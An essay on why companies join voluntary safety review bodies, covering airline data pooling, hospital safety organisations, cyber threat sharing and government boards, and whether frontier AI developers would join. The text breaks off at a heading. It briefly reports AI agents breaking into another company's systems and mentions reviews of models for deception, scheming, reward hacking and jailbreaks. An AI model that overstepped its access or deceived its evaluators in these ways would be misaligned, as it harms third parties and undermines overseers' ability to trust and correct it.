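# Why companies join voluntary safety and security review bodies, and whether frontier AI developers would

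## What a review body does and how a company decides to join

A review body is an organisation or committee that examines companies' safety or security practices and reports findings or gives advice. Some industries have had such bodies for decades. American nuclear operators send engineers to inspect one another's plants, and airlines, hospitals and chemical manufacturers also let outsiders examine how they work. The companies that build the most advanced AI models started using outside reviewers later, and a few now let small research organisations test unreleased models and read internal safety documents.

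A review is voluntary if no law requires the company to take part, even if it is under strong pressure to do so. In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside groups that would assess its models from inside the company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, remarked that nobody forced OpenAI to do this. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* attributed the agreements to political pressure after OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Both accounts can be right, and the agreements count as voluntary either way.

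Many review bodies are also multi-stakeholder, which means that people from more than one group (companies, government, researchers, civil society) run or staff them. This mix helps distinguish them from similar institutions. Unlike a regulator, a voluntary body cannot demand documents or punish a company for refusing, so its reviewers learn about a company's inner workings only with the company's consent.

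A trade association works for its members. The Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit association of large AI companies, publishes technical guidance on managing the risks of advanced models. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored 16 companies on their promises to the US government. The Forum's six members averaged 74.4%, and the other ten companies averaged 40.7%. The guidance may have helped, or the more diligent companies may have been the ones that joined. Either way, publishing guidance is different from examining a member and reporting the findings.

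A consultant examines a company, but the company pays, sets the question and decides who reads the answer. Some reviewers refuse payment for this reason. According to its *Featured Research*, the nonprofit METR, which tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, takes no money for its risk assessments, although Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access and free use of their models. Unpaid reviewers still rely on companies for access, and Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, warn that a reviewer may suspect that future work or continued access depends on favourable findings.

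### Kinds of review body

An advisory board gives opinions on questions that the company brings to it, and usually sees only what the company shows it. Twitter's Trust and Safety Council was an advisory board of outside organisations that the company consulted from 2016 until it dissolved the council in 2022. A peer-review institute sends experienced people from member companies to inspect another member, as the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations does in the United States.

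An incident review board meets after something has gone wrong, reconstructs the events and draws lessons for others. The US government's Cyber Safety Review Board, which brought together officials and industry specialists, did this for major computer intrusions. A self-regulatory organisation writes rules for its members and can punish them. FINRA, which supervises American securities brokers, is the usual example, though it is a borderline case of a voluntary body because the law leaves most brokers little choice about joining.

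External evaluators and auditors, such as METR, test a company's products or check its claims. They are often single organisations, so the arrangement is multi-stakeholder only in the sense that it involves both researchers and the company. Brundage and colleagues use the word "audit" only for work that verifies a developer's safety and security claims and judges its practices against relevant standards, with deep and secure access to non-public information. When they surveyed the field at the end of 2025, they found only a few engagements that reached even the lowest of their four levels of assurance.

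### Why public information is not enough

Frontier AI developers are the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Brundage and colleagues count a model as frontier if it is no more than a year behind the state of the art. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are well-known examples of frontier developers.

Anyone can pay to use most of these companies' released products, and the companies publish long documents about them. But a developer may run its most dangerous systems only internally, where customers can't test them. It may also have good reason to withhold details, such as how a model could help someone build a biological weapon. Readers of a published test result can seldom tell under what conditions the company ran the test, or whether it softened or omitted bad results.

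*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) shows how much a published safety case can leave unclear to outside reviewers. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. Google DeepMind had published one for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro, arguing that the model lacked the ability to cause severe harm by secretly pursuing goals its developer did not intend. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on it for three months, working mostly from public documents. They could not establish whether DeepMind had relied on the argument when it decided to release the model, whether "the model" included the tools and memory attached to it, or whether "internal deployment" meant a few teams or all of Google, which has roughly 185,000 employees. The safety case did not define severe harm, so the reviewers had to supply their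 own definition. They also called the document unusually explicit for the industry, so other companies' publications probably have larger gaps.

### One review from start to finish

Two recent engagements show how a review runs. METR reviewed part of a risk report by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, and the findings have been published. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, was due to start a six-week pilot at OpenAI in early December 2026, and the terms are public in some detail.

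The company and the review body first agree on the scope of the review. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a review of OpenAI's internal tests for behaviours such as deception, manipulation and reward hacking (getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring). After agreeing to a scope, the company can no longer decide alone which parts of its work are examined, but it knows the limits of what it will expose. A narrow scope is easier for the company, but outsiders learn less. Brundage and colleagues point out that it can also let a company honour a commitment in form while leaving critical risks unexamined.

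The company next gives reviewers access to confidential information. Transluce's staff are to see a handful of models, at least one of them internal-only, along with the models' raw written reasoning, transcripts from earlier training and testing, and safety documentation. OpenAI approves each team member beforehand and decides on any further request, while Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI declined. Terms can be tighter. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo Research, another of the four groups, must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee whom the company has not approved in advance. Each such control lowers the risk of a leak, but it also reduces what the company can gain from granting access, which is the ability to point to a judgement by people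 who saw the evidence.

The examination mostly takes up the company's time. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* records that METR received a draft of an internal Anthropic review and answers to more than two dozen questions, which someone at Anthropic had to write. In return, outsiders may find a fault before an attacker exploits it or it causes an accident. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that specialists at a US government centre found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf.

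The reviewers then write their own assessment, and the company does not control what it concludes. For example, Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR (2026) judged that the evidence in Anthropic's report was inadequate to establish this. The argument relied on a staff survey that had too small a sample, among other faults, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one.

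Most reviewers let the company reply before they finish. The company can correct factual errors and add evidence, but its objections then go on record beside the findings. The review's rules determine how much a reply can change. Anthropic planned revisions to its report, and METR wrote a second review to cover them. But METR published both reviews and directed readers to the first, which judged the report as Anthropic had first submitted it. At OpenAI, Transluce can take disputes over access or redactions to executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

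The published report can help or hurt the company's public reputation more than any other part of the review. Transluce has editorial control, but OpenAI sees the text in advance and may request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information, and Transluce may not publish anything about internal-only models. The full version goes to the Safety and Security Committee. METR's report on Anthropic was unflattering because it found the evidence inadequate, but it also gave the company a useful independent endorsement. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because of other evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests.

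Follow-up commits the company to further rounds of review. OpenAI and Transluce plan a fuller assessment in early 2027, and METR has said it will publish again if Anthropic's final changes alter METR's opinion. Brundage and colleagues argue that findings about AI systems can become misleading within days or weeks as the systems change, so a company that wants to keep citing a good result has to keep giving reviewers access.

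### The participation condition

A company deciding whether to join compares its situation inside the body with its situation outside. Some benefits, such as a confidential report or a certificate, go only to members because the body can withhold them from everyone else. Let M be their value to the company. Other benefits are common to the whole industry. If reviews make a serious accident less likely, every company is safer, including those that are never reviewed. Let G(n) be the value to this company of the common benefits when n other companies take part, and G(n+1) their value when it takes part as well. The drawbacks of joining are access (A), delay (D) and adverse findings (F), where F is the chance of a bad finding multiplied by the damage it would do.

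Inside, the company receives M + G(n+1) − A − D − F. Outside, it receives G(n). It therefore joins only if

M + [G(n+1) − G(n)] > A + D + F.

The bracketed term is the company's share of the common benefits that its own participation adds. It excludes the benefits that other members' participation produces, because the company gets those whether or not it joins. A penalty for staying out, such as a lost contract, counts as a members-only benefit on the left side, because joining avoids it.

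Fees are probably the smallest cost for a large developer. Brundage and colleagues guess, with very high uncertainty, that a light audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, and that one that takes months and relies less on the company's word would cost $1 million or more. Delay and adverse findings could cost far more, but nobody has published good figures for either.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that there are five developers of equal size. Each one that joins makes an industry-wide accident less likely, which is worth $4 million a year to each of the five, member or not. Joining costs $10 million a year: $3 million for access, $5 million for delayed releases and $2 million for adverse findings (a one-in-five chance of a finding that does $10 million of damage). Members also receive reports worth $3 million that non-members don't see.

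| Other companies in the body | Company's gain if it stays out | Company's gain if it joins |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | −$3 million |
| 2 | $8 million | $5 million |
| 4 | $16 million | $13 million |

If the other four companies join, the fifth gains $16 million a year without joining, but would gain only $13 million as a member. The condition fails because 3 + 4 is less than 10, and the shortfall is $3 million however many others take part. Staying out is free riding, which means enjoying a benefit that others' participation creates without bearing the cost of taking part. A company may do this even if it sincerely wants the body to succeed. But if all five reason this way, none joins and each gets nothing, although full membership would have given each $13 million.

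Wildeford's *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* describes the same trap among AI companies as a prisoner's dilemma. His version is harsher than the table because a company that skips safety work also moves faster and may take market share from those that do it. He adds that companies can withdraw from voluntary commitments whenever they like, with little immediate consequence. The condition therefore has to hold every year, since a body that satisfies it at its founding can lose members later. Brundage and colleagues worry that if only some developers accept audits, the careful ones will bear the cost and the public will remain exposed to the developers with the weakest safety practices.

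This result depends on the value of the reports staying fixed at $3 million, and it might not. Suppose the reports draw on the other members' reviews and are worth $2.5 million for each other member. A company would still not join alone, since 0 + 4 is less than 10. But with three other members, the sum is 7.5 + 4, which is more than 10. Four companies that joined together would each want to stay, and the fifth would want to follow, so the difficulty would be getting the first four to join at once.

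Several incentives could count toward the left side of the inequality. A body can reserve some benefits for members, such as information from other members' reviews or a hearing with government. A good reputation partly benefits the company that earned it and partly the whole industry, while protection from a shared accident benefits every company. Legislators, courts, insurers and customers can also create members-only benefits by making legal protection, insurance or contracts depend on review. Public purpose works differently, because leaders or employees who care about the benefit to others will count that benefit as a reason to join. In the first example, one company's participation is worth a total of $20 million to the five companies. A company whose leaders gave full weight to that sum would join, because it exceeds the cost by $13 million.

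## Information that members receive

When a company joins a review body, reviewers may find faults in its operations, and other members may share what they learned from their own failures and from attacks on them. Both kinds of information count toward M, the value of the benefits that only members get, but M grows with membership only if members learn from one another.

Findings about the company itself are worth roughly the same no matter how many others have joined. They can be worth a lot, because organisations overlook much of what goes wrong inside them. The US health department's watchdog, the HHS Office of Inspector General, reports in *The Patient Safety Organization Program* (2025) that hospitals' own monitoring missed 49% of the events in which hospitalised Medicare patients came to harm. But a company can also hire a consultant to look for its faults, so a review body's findings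 add to M only if its reviewers see something a consultant would miss, perhaps because they have examined similar companies.

Lessons from other members are harder to buy, because consultants usually owe their clients confidentiality. A company also cannot collect information about its rivals' failures on its own. Each company that joins adds more lessons, as in the earlier example, where reports were worth $2.5 million for every other member. Nuclear operators exchange lessons this way, and American airlines have built an especially large system for it.

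### How airlines pool their data

Two crashes in 1996 killed 340 people in the United States, 110 on ValuJet flight 592 and 230 on TWA flight 800. *A Stellar CAST* (Matthews, 2007) recounts that a White House commission responded in February 1997 with a goal of cutting the fatal accident rate by 80% within ten years. The US aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and the industry formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) later that year.

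CAST brings together airline associations, aircraft and engine makers, pilots' and air traffic controllers' unions, and government agencies including the FAA and NASA. FAA slides describe CAST's decisions as consensual and its members' commitments as voluntary. The team studies a risk, agrees on a measure to reduce it, and leaves adoption to the airlines. Its members have adopted more than 100 such measures.

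Investigators can learn a lot from a crash, but only after people have died, and crashes became too rare to reveal every risk. So in 2007 government and industry set up a second programme, Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS), to study the many more flights that end safely. Participants contribute voluntary reports from pilots, mechanics and other staff, and data that aircraft record in flight. The FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety* (2018) lists 46 scheduled airlines, 63 corporate operators, ten universities, five manufacturers and two maintenance organisations as participants. The operators that supplied data accounted for 99% of American commercial airline operations.

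MITRE, a nonprofit research organisation, has analysed the data since the programme began. Its role as an intermediary matters because airlines compete and the FAA can punish them. Analysts remove details that would identify an airline or crew, combine the records, and look for patterns across the fleet. An airline can then compare its own rate of some event, such as an unstable landing approach, with the rate for the whole pool, without learning which competitor had which problem. Airline staff also attend InfoShare, a twice-yearly meeting where more than 800 safety professionals discuss problems and remedies in confidence.

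One early study concerned terrain warnings, which alert pilots who are flying too close to the ground. Voluntary reports showed that pilots often thought the alerts were wrong or too cautious, and were becoming desensitised to them. ASIAS analysts identified the conditions that set off alerts when aircraft were in no danger. CAST then adopted two measures to reduce false alerts, and pilots reported fewer of them. A single airline might have noticed its own pilots' complaints, but the pooled data let analysts compare many airports and aircraft, and later check whether the measures had worked.

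Such reports can expose an airline to punishment, since they may describe violations of FAA rules. The FAA therefore relies on remedies such as training and better procedures when a violation was caused by a flawed procedure, a simple error or a misunderstanding. It reserves legal enforcement for reckless conduct, flagrant violations and refusals to correct a fault. In 2017, for example, an airline crew landed on a taxiway by mistake and reported it voluntarily. The crew explained that they had seen only the taxiway lights, because a flooded electrical box had put out the runway lights. If they had expected punishment, they would have had less reason to report this, and the next crew might have made the same error.

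Reporting can still bring unwelcome attention from the FAA. If an airline discloses that its pilots strayed into restricted airspace, an inspector will schedule extra checks of its flight training. Inspectors may also increase their surveillance of an airline that has failed to assess a risk identified by CAST or ASIAS. Airlines exchange data voluntarily, but the FAA can ground them, and since 2018 it has required scheduled airlines to run their own systems for finding and managing hazards.

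### How much of the fall in accidents to credit

The FAA reports that fatality risk in American commercial aviation fell by 83% from 1998 to 2008. According to the timeline in ASIAS's *About*, CAST reported in late 2007 that the fatal accident rate had fallen by 83%. These measures differ because the accident rate counts a crash that kills one person the same as a crash that kills 200. MITRE credits the whole reduction to CAST, while the FAA also credits new aircraft, regulations and other activities.

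ASIAS's pooled data can explain very little of the 83% fall, because ASIAS received its charter in 2007 and finished its first study in 2008, when the fall was almost complete. The terrain-warning study is better evidence for ASIAS, because analysts found a specific problem and could see what happened after the remedy. The FAA also reports that the most recent 22 measures CAST had adopted by 2018 were based on ASIAS data.

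The Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) and ASIAS have probably made flying safer, but nobody can say by how much. Crashes are now so rare that a statistical test would be difficult. CAST's *2000–2022 Fatality Risk Pareto* (2023) counts 65 accidents over 23 years that killed someone or destroyed an aircraft. It puts their combined fatality risk at 13.9 full planeloads, counting an accident that kills a quarter of the people on board as a quarter of a planeload. That is about 0.6 planeloads a year, and one more crash without survivors would have raised the 23-year total by 7%. Researchers also lack a comparison group, because almost every large American airline takes part.

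### What hospitals gain, and why some decline

American hospitals also share accounts of their errors, but their main legal fear is being sued by a patient. In 2005 Congress passed the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act, which created patient safety organisations. These are private bodies that collect reports from hospitals and other health care providers, analyse them and suggest improvements. The Act made the reports privileged, so courts generally cannot order a hospital to hand them over. The privilege covers material that a hospital prepares for and sends to its patient safety organisation, but not the patient's medical record.

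The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Patient Safety Organizations* (2019) contains the best evidence on why hospitals accept or refuse this offer. The office surveyed a random sample of general hospitals in 2018 and received 474 replies, a 79% response rate. It estimated that 59% of general hospitals worked with a patient safety organisation ten years after the programme started operating.

| Hospitals | Reason | Share citing it |
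|---|---|---|
| Taking part | Opportunity to improve patient safety | 94% |
| Taking part | Learning from analysis of pooled data | 87% |
| Taking part | Legal protection for reports | 83% |
| Not taking part | Overlap with other safety work | 97% |
| Not taking part | Workload | 87% |
| Not taking part | Doubt about the legal protection | 75% |
| Not taking part | Too little value | 67% |
| Not taking part | Unfamiliarity with the programme | 61% |

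The percentages for participants count only hospitals that called a reason "very important", while those for non-participants count any degree of importance, so comparing figures across the two groups would be misleading. But the table shows that legal protection attracts hospitals that trust it, and that doubts about it help keep others away.

Court decisions support those doubts. The Kentucky Supreme Court held in 2014 that the Act did not protect reports that hospitals create to comply with state law, and the Florida Supreme Court reached a similar conclusion in 2017. The US Supreme Court declined to review either case. One patient safety organisation told the inspector general that some Florida hospitals had not reported safety information because they were unsure it would be protected. Even among participating hospitals nationwide, about half called this uncertainty a challenge.

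In the survey, 97% of hospitals that had joined a patient safety organisation found the relationship valuable, and 80% thought the analysis had helped to prevent harm. One hospital learned from its organisation that a medical device could malfunction, found the device on its premises and fixed the problem. Many organisations also hold "safe tables", confidential meetings where staff from different hospitals discuss errors. One organisation's membership quadrupled after it started holding them. Its staff observed that providers who hesitated to submit reports would still talk in a protected setting.

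The HHS Office of Inspector General did not verify these judgements, and the national results are much weaker. In 2008, 27% of hospitalised Medicare patients were harmed by their care, compared with 25% in 2018. Many things affect that rate, and two-fifths of hospitals had not joined the programme, so the rate cannot show whether the programme helped its members. But the office concluded in 2025 that the programme had fallen short of its aim of improving safety nationwide.

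Part of the problem is that hospitals and their patient safety organisations gain little from contributing to the national network of databases, which the Act set up to combine reports from all such organisations. In 2022 only three of 44 organisations that worked with hospitals contributed, and the network received 200,110 reports. One organisation collects about 500,000 a year. To contribute, organisations must convert their records into a standard format, and in return they receive mostly broad statistics that hospitals find hard to use. Some hospitals also fear that the health department would punish them for the events they disclose, although the department has no access to identifiable reports.

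The privilege may also harm patients. Experts at a patient advocacy group told the inspector general that hospitals could report an event solely to keep it from the patient's family. The office did not establish that hospitals do this, but any rule that keeps candid reports out of court also keeps them from some people with good reason to read them.

### Cyber threat-sharing centres and the 2015 Act

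An attacker can use the same method against many companies' computer networks. Since the late 1990s, banks, energy companies and other industries have therefore run threat-sharing centres, usually called information sharing and analysis centres. A bank that detects an intrusion might send its centre the internet address the attacker used, or a digital fingerprint of the malicious file. The centre can remove the bank's name and alert the other members, which then block the address or search their own systems for the file. The alert may lose its value within days if the attacker changes method, so members need to share information without waiting weeks for legal review.

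Congress tried to reduce those risks with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Temporarily Extended* (Alger, 2026) quotes security specialists who describe its main protections. Companies that share under the Act have some protection from lawsuits, and an antitrust exemption lets rivals exchange threat data. Regulators may not use the data to bring enforcement actions, and the public cannot obtain it through freedom-of-information requests. The Act covers cyber threat indicators and defensive measures, whether companies share them with one another or with the government.

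In early December 2026 these protections were in force, but only through December 11. The law first expired on September 30, 2025, and Congress has since renewed it for a few months at a time. Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026) reports that it lapsed during the government shutdown in autumn 2025 and briefly again in early 2026. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible for the law, has blocked a long renewal because he wants changes to address free speech concerns. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* (2026) reports that the House had passed a defence bill that would extend the Act through 2035, but the Senate had not begun debating its own version.

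The Act's latest renewal is attached to a temporary funding law. The Ritz Herald's *Congress Clears Major Energy Permitting Overhaul as Shutdown Talks Continue* (2026) reported on December 4 that negotiators were discussing about three more months of government funding. Another temporary law could renew the Act again, as earlier ones did, but Congress had not agreed on one.

The 2025 lapse offers a rough test of whether companies need the protection. If liability was their main worry, sharing should have dropped as soon as the Act expired. According to Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September* (2026), the effect on sharing appeared limited. But an executive quoted by Alger said that some organisations had stopped sharing entirely until the protections returned. Both could be true if most companies expected a quick renewal and a cautious minority did not.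 Neither account includes a count of reports before and after the lapse, so they cannot show what a permanent expiry would do.

### Why members withhold what they know

A company might join a body for the alerts and send none of its own. Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn analysed this problem in a 2003 model of companies that share computer security information.

In a simplified example with invented numbers, two companies each spend $10 million a year on security and agree to share what they learn, half of which is useful to the other. Each could then cut its spending to $8 million and still be safer than before, because it would gain $4 million worth of protection from its partner, for a total of $12 million worth.

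| What the companies do | Protection for company 1 | Protection for company 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both share | $12 million | $12 million |
| Only company 2 shares | $12 million | $8 million |
| Neither shares | $8 million | $8 million |

But company 1's extra protection comes entirely from company 2's information. If company 1 stops sharing, it keeps its $12 million of protection and avoids the burdens of sharing, such as paying for legal advice or risking a leak. Company 2 has the same incentive. If both withhold information and keep their spending at $8 million, they are less safe than before the agreement. Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn concluded that sharing could benefit every member, but that companies would need a further incentive to share as agreed.

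Gal-Or and Ghose added competition for customers in a 2005 model. A company risks losing business if news of a breach leaks, but better security raises demand for its product and eases the pressure to cut prices. They found that sharing is worth more to larger companies and in markets where customers see the products as close substitutes. They also found that sharing and spending on security encourage each other, whereas in the 2003 model companies that share spend less.

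The results of these mathematical models depend on assumptions about customers and costs. Still, the 2003 model fits the hospital database well. Patient safety organisations can use the database's published statistics whether or not they contribute, and most don't. ASIAS has done better at attracting contributions, partly because airlines already collect flight data and get a useful comparison with the pooled data in return. The FAA's limits on punishment also make contributing less risky.

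### What the Frontier Model Forum shares

The closest equivalent among AI developers is the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Google's *Frontier Model Forum*, the founders' joint announcement, listed information sharing among companies and governments as one of three areas of work. Amazon and Meta joined later, but xAI is not among the six members.

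In March 2025 the members signed a voluntary agreement to share information about the risks of their most advanced models. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* sets out three categories:

- **Vulnerabilities** are weaknesses in a model or its safeguards. They include jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to ignore its restrictions, and attempts to corrupt its training data.
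- **Threats** concern people who try to steal or tamper with models, and the methods they use.
- **Capabilities of concern** are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to make biological weapons, carrying out cyberattacks or acting without human control.

The agreement also lets recipients use the information only for safety and security. A recipient can use a report to improve its safeguards, test its own models, prepare for incidents or train a model to close a known safety gap. This restriction addresses the worry that a detailed account of how a model acquired a dangerous ability could help a rival build a more capable model.

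Little is publicly known about the agreement's results. The Frontier Model Forum describes its first year as promising and reports "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms", but it gives no count of the reports that members exchanged, no example of a fault that a member fixed, and no outside evaluation. The terrain-warning study lets outsiders check whether ASIAS works, but they cannot yet do the same for this agreement. Some secrecy is sensible because publishing a jailbreak would help attackers, but the Forum could publish totals without that risk.

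The Forum's explanation of why companies withhold information is similar to what hospitals told the inspector general. Companies fear penalties from regulators, lawsuits and loss of competitive advantage, and they are more cautious when they are unsure what the law allows. The Forum also warns that companies will share less if taking part in an exchange can oblige them to file a formal incident report.

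The 2015 Act probably removes only some of these fears. Its definition of cyber threat information fairly easily covers an account of hackers trying to steal a model, but probably not a finding that a model can deceive its testers or give useful advice on a biological weapon. The Forum has made its own legal arrangements to protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law, but a private agreement cannot stop a court from ordering disclosure.

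### Whether a leading developer learns enough from its rivals

Pooling incident reports helps a company most when it sees few incidents itself. Suppose a new kind of attack occurs 20 times a year across all AI developers, and each company sees attacks in proportion to how much people use its models. A developer with 5% of the use would see one attack itself but learn of all 20 through the pool. A developer with half the use would see ten itself, so the pool would only double the number it knows about, and that developer would also supply half of the reports.

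Doubling could still matter if the attack is rare and serious. Attackers can try the same jailbreak on several companies' models, and a leading developer would want to hear about it before being attacked. Gal-Or and Ghose's results also suggest that leading developers would benefit from sharing, since they are large and many customers could switch between their products. The argument is strongest for threats and vulnerabilities, because a warning protects a rival without improving its product much.

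The developer of the most capable model has less to learn from other members about dangerous capabilities, because its model will often be the first to acquire them. It would then be giving away early knowledge, and perhaps trade secrets, in return for reports on problems it has already seen. But some failures do not depend on having the best model. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, and any developer that runs similar agents would want to know how that happened, even if its own models were better.

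Even if a leading developer values this information, it may not need a review body to get it. The Forum's six members already exchange warnings without letting anyone examine their operations, and much safety research is public. Similarly, 97% of hospitals that declined to join a patient safety organisation cited overlap with other safety work. The developer would probably share information about attacks for its own benefit, but that benefit alone is unlikely to persuade it to accept outside review.

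A review body could tell members what reviewers have found inside other companies, which the Forum does not do. A developer might learn that testers at three rivals had made the same mistake, even if those rivals had not noticed it and so could not have reported it to the Forum. These findings would be hard to anonymize because the industry is so small. Removing an airline's name from a report gives the airline real protection when 46 airlines contribute. With six developers, a description of the model or the incident could be enough for engineers at the other five to guess whose it was. The body would therefore have to protect its members mainly by restricting who reads the findings and how they may use them.

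## Access to government and influence over rules

Companies can warn one another about attacks, but only officials can tell them which rules a government is planning or what its intelligence agencies know about the attackers. A company can get better access to those officials by joining a public committee or by signing an agreement that lets a government institute test its products.

A company with access to government may learn early that officials want a new kind of test, and can then plan a product release around it. Officials may tell it about threats they keep from the public. Its security staff get to know the people they would call during an attack. The company can also argue for standards it already meets.

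How much access and influence add to M, the value of members-only benefits, depends on who else benefits. Early notice of a rule is worth most while rivals don't have it. If a company persuades officials to drop a costly requirement for everyone, rivals that didn't take part gain as much as it does. But if it persuades officials to make its own practices the standard, its rivals have to change theirs.

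### What political access is worth

Researchers have tried to measure what companies gain from ties to government. The three studies below concern access in general, and none covers a review body.

Hillman, Zardkoohi and Bierman (1999), in *Corporate political strategies and firm performance*, studied companies whose representatives went to serve in the US government. They used an event study, which compares a company's share price around a piece of news with the price expected from movements in the wider market, and found that these links raised the companies' value. But government officials have powers that committee advisers lack, so the result is weak evidence of the value of a committee seat.

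*All the President's Friends* (Brown and Huang, 2017) matched White House visitor logs with the names of executives at 1,500 large American companies and found 2,286 meetings with federal officials between January 2009 and December 2015. From ten days before a meeting to 40 days after it, shares in the visiting executives' companies gained about 0.865% more than expected, or about $86.5 million for a company worth $10 billion.

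A company might seek a meeting when its prospects are already improving, so the meeting may not cause the gain. Brown and Huang tested for this in two ways. First, they found no significant gain after cancelled visits, although a company may also cancel because its prospects have changed. Second, in the three days after Donald Trump won the 2016 election, shares in companies with access to the Obama White House did about 0.8 percentage points worse than shares in similar companies without it, after allowing for campaign contributions, lobbying and government contracts. The second test is more convincing because few investors expected the result. It also suggests that access loses value when the government changes.

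Meetings with the president and his top aides accounted for most of the gain. Extra government contracts explained only about a tenth of it. Brown and Huang also found signs that visitors received more relief from regulation, and that political uncertainty did less to discourage them from investing.

*Business executives' service on UK government boards and firm performance* (Andrews and Fahey, 2025) is the study closest to the case of a committee seat. It covers executives who kept their company jobs while serving on the boards of government departments and agencies. These board members attend five to eight meetings a year and are paid up to £20,000. They must declare conflicts of interest, but a conflict does not rule out an appointment. The study follows 2,049 companies from 2008 to 2021 and compares each company with itself in other years, adjusting for its size, age and stock market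 listing.

Companies with at least one executive on a board had higher profits the following year. The estimated rise in post-tax profit was £24.4 million for a company that placed its first executive in 2021, and £45.2 million in a calculation covering the whole period. Andrews and Fahey found no significant link between the number of executives a company had on boards and its profit, although companies with more executives on boards had higher sales and market value. Causation could also run the other way, since they found that companies with higher sales and pre-tax profits were more likely to have an executive on a board.

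Their finding that companies with executives on boards paid less corporation tax looks doubtful. The average tax figure in their data is minus £34.9 million, and average profit is £29.1 million lower after tax than before, so the data probably record tax payments as negative numbers. If so, their estimate means that these companies paid more tax, as more profitable companies usually do.

Even if the profit estimates are right, Andrews and Fahey could not tell whether companies gained through contracts, weaker regulation or investor confidence. The boards also differ from a review body because they oversee government departments, not companies. A company under review may get to know officials just as well, but those officials also learn about its faults.

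### Three American boards

Most American advisory committees operate under a 1972 law. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Advisory Committee Act* (2016), the law requires committees to balance viewpoints fairly and, with some exceptions, to open their meetings to the public. A member's duties depend on the type of appointment. Special government employees, who work up to 130 days a year, must follow some ethics and financial disclosure rules. Representatives speak for an interest such as an industry and do not have to disclose their finances.

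**The National Security Telecommunications Advisory Committee** dates from 1982, when the US government was breaking up AT&T and could no longer rely on one company to keep telephone lines working in a war. President Reagan's order allowed up to 30 members, who have mostly been chief executives of telecommunications and technology companies. They could advise the president but had no power to investigate anyone. Officials gave them classified briefings on threats. One of the committee's early proposals led to a national centre, opened in 1984, where company and government staff work together to restore communications in an emergency.

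Reagan's order called for members who represented parts of the industry, so they were expected to have commercial interests. That is less worrying on a committee that gives general advice than on one that judges particular companies.

**The Cyber Safety Review Board** did judge particular companies. President Biden ordered its creation in 2021, and it began work in 2022 with 15 members. About half were senior officials, and the rest were specialists from companies and other private organisations. It could not force anyone to hand over documents or answer questions. Its three reports covered a flaw in the widely used Log4j software, a group of young hackers called Lapsus$, and a 2023 intrusion into Microsoft's email service.

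In that intrusion, hackers linked to China used a Microsoft signing key to read the email of 22 organisations, including US government departments. Microsoft cooperated with the inquiry, but the board concluded in 2024 that the company could have prevented the intrusion and that its security culture was inadequate. Microsoft had published an explanation of how the hackers got the key, and corrected it only after the board repeatedly asked about it. So a voluntary body can publish severe findings about a powerful company, at least if the company thinks refusing to cooperate would look worse.

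The board handled conflicts of interest case by case. Its deputy chair, Heather Adkins, worked for Google, a competitor of Microsoft, and another member replaced her as deputy chair for the Microsoft review. At a Senate hearing in January 2024, critics argued that part-time members with jobs in the security industry could not be independent enough. Biden had ordered the board to start with the SolarWinds attack, in which Russian hackers entered government networks through a software update, but it reviewed Log4j instead. Nobody has shown that a company caused the change, but people are more likely to suspect this when a board has closer ties to industry.

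**The Homeland Security AI Safety and Security Board** was the only one of these boards set up for AI. The Department of Homeland Security announced its 22 members in April 2024. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Alphabet and Nvidia served alongside civil rights leaders, academics, a governor and a mayor. The board advised on the use of AI in critical infrastructure such as power grids and had no authority to inspect a model or a company.

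In November 2024 the department published a voluntary framework, developed with the board, that set out responsibilities for AI developers, cloud providers and infrastructure operators. It encouraged developers to support independent assessments of models that posed heightened risks to infrastructure. Developers' chief executives sat on the board, so they had a say in guidance about their companies' duties. The department had created both this board and the Cyber Safety Review Board under a law that lets the secretary exempt a committee from the 1972 rules on balance and openness.

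In January 2025, when Trump returned to office, the department ended all memberships on its advisory committees. Press reports listed the telecommunications committee among those affected, although Reagan's order remained in place and a president could appoint new members. Trump also revoked the order behind the AI board. The Cyber Safety Review Board was then investigating Chinese intrusions into American telephone companies, and its members lost their seats before they could report their findings. Executives who had joined these boards for access to officials lost that access within days of the change of government, much as Brown and Huang's finding about elections would suggest.

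### Testing agreements with the US government

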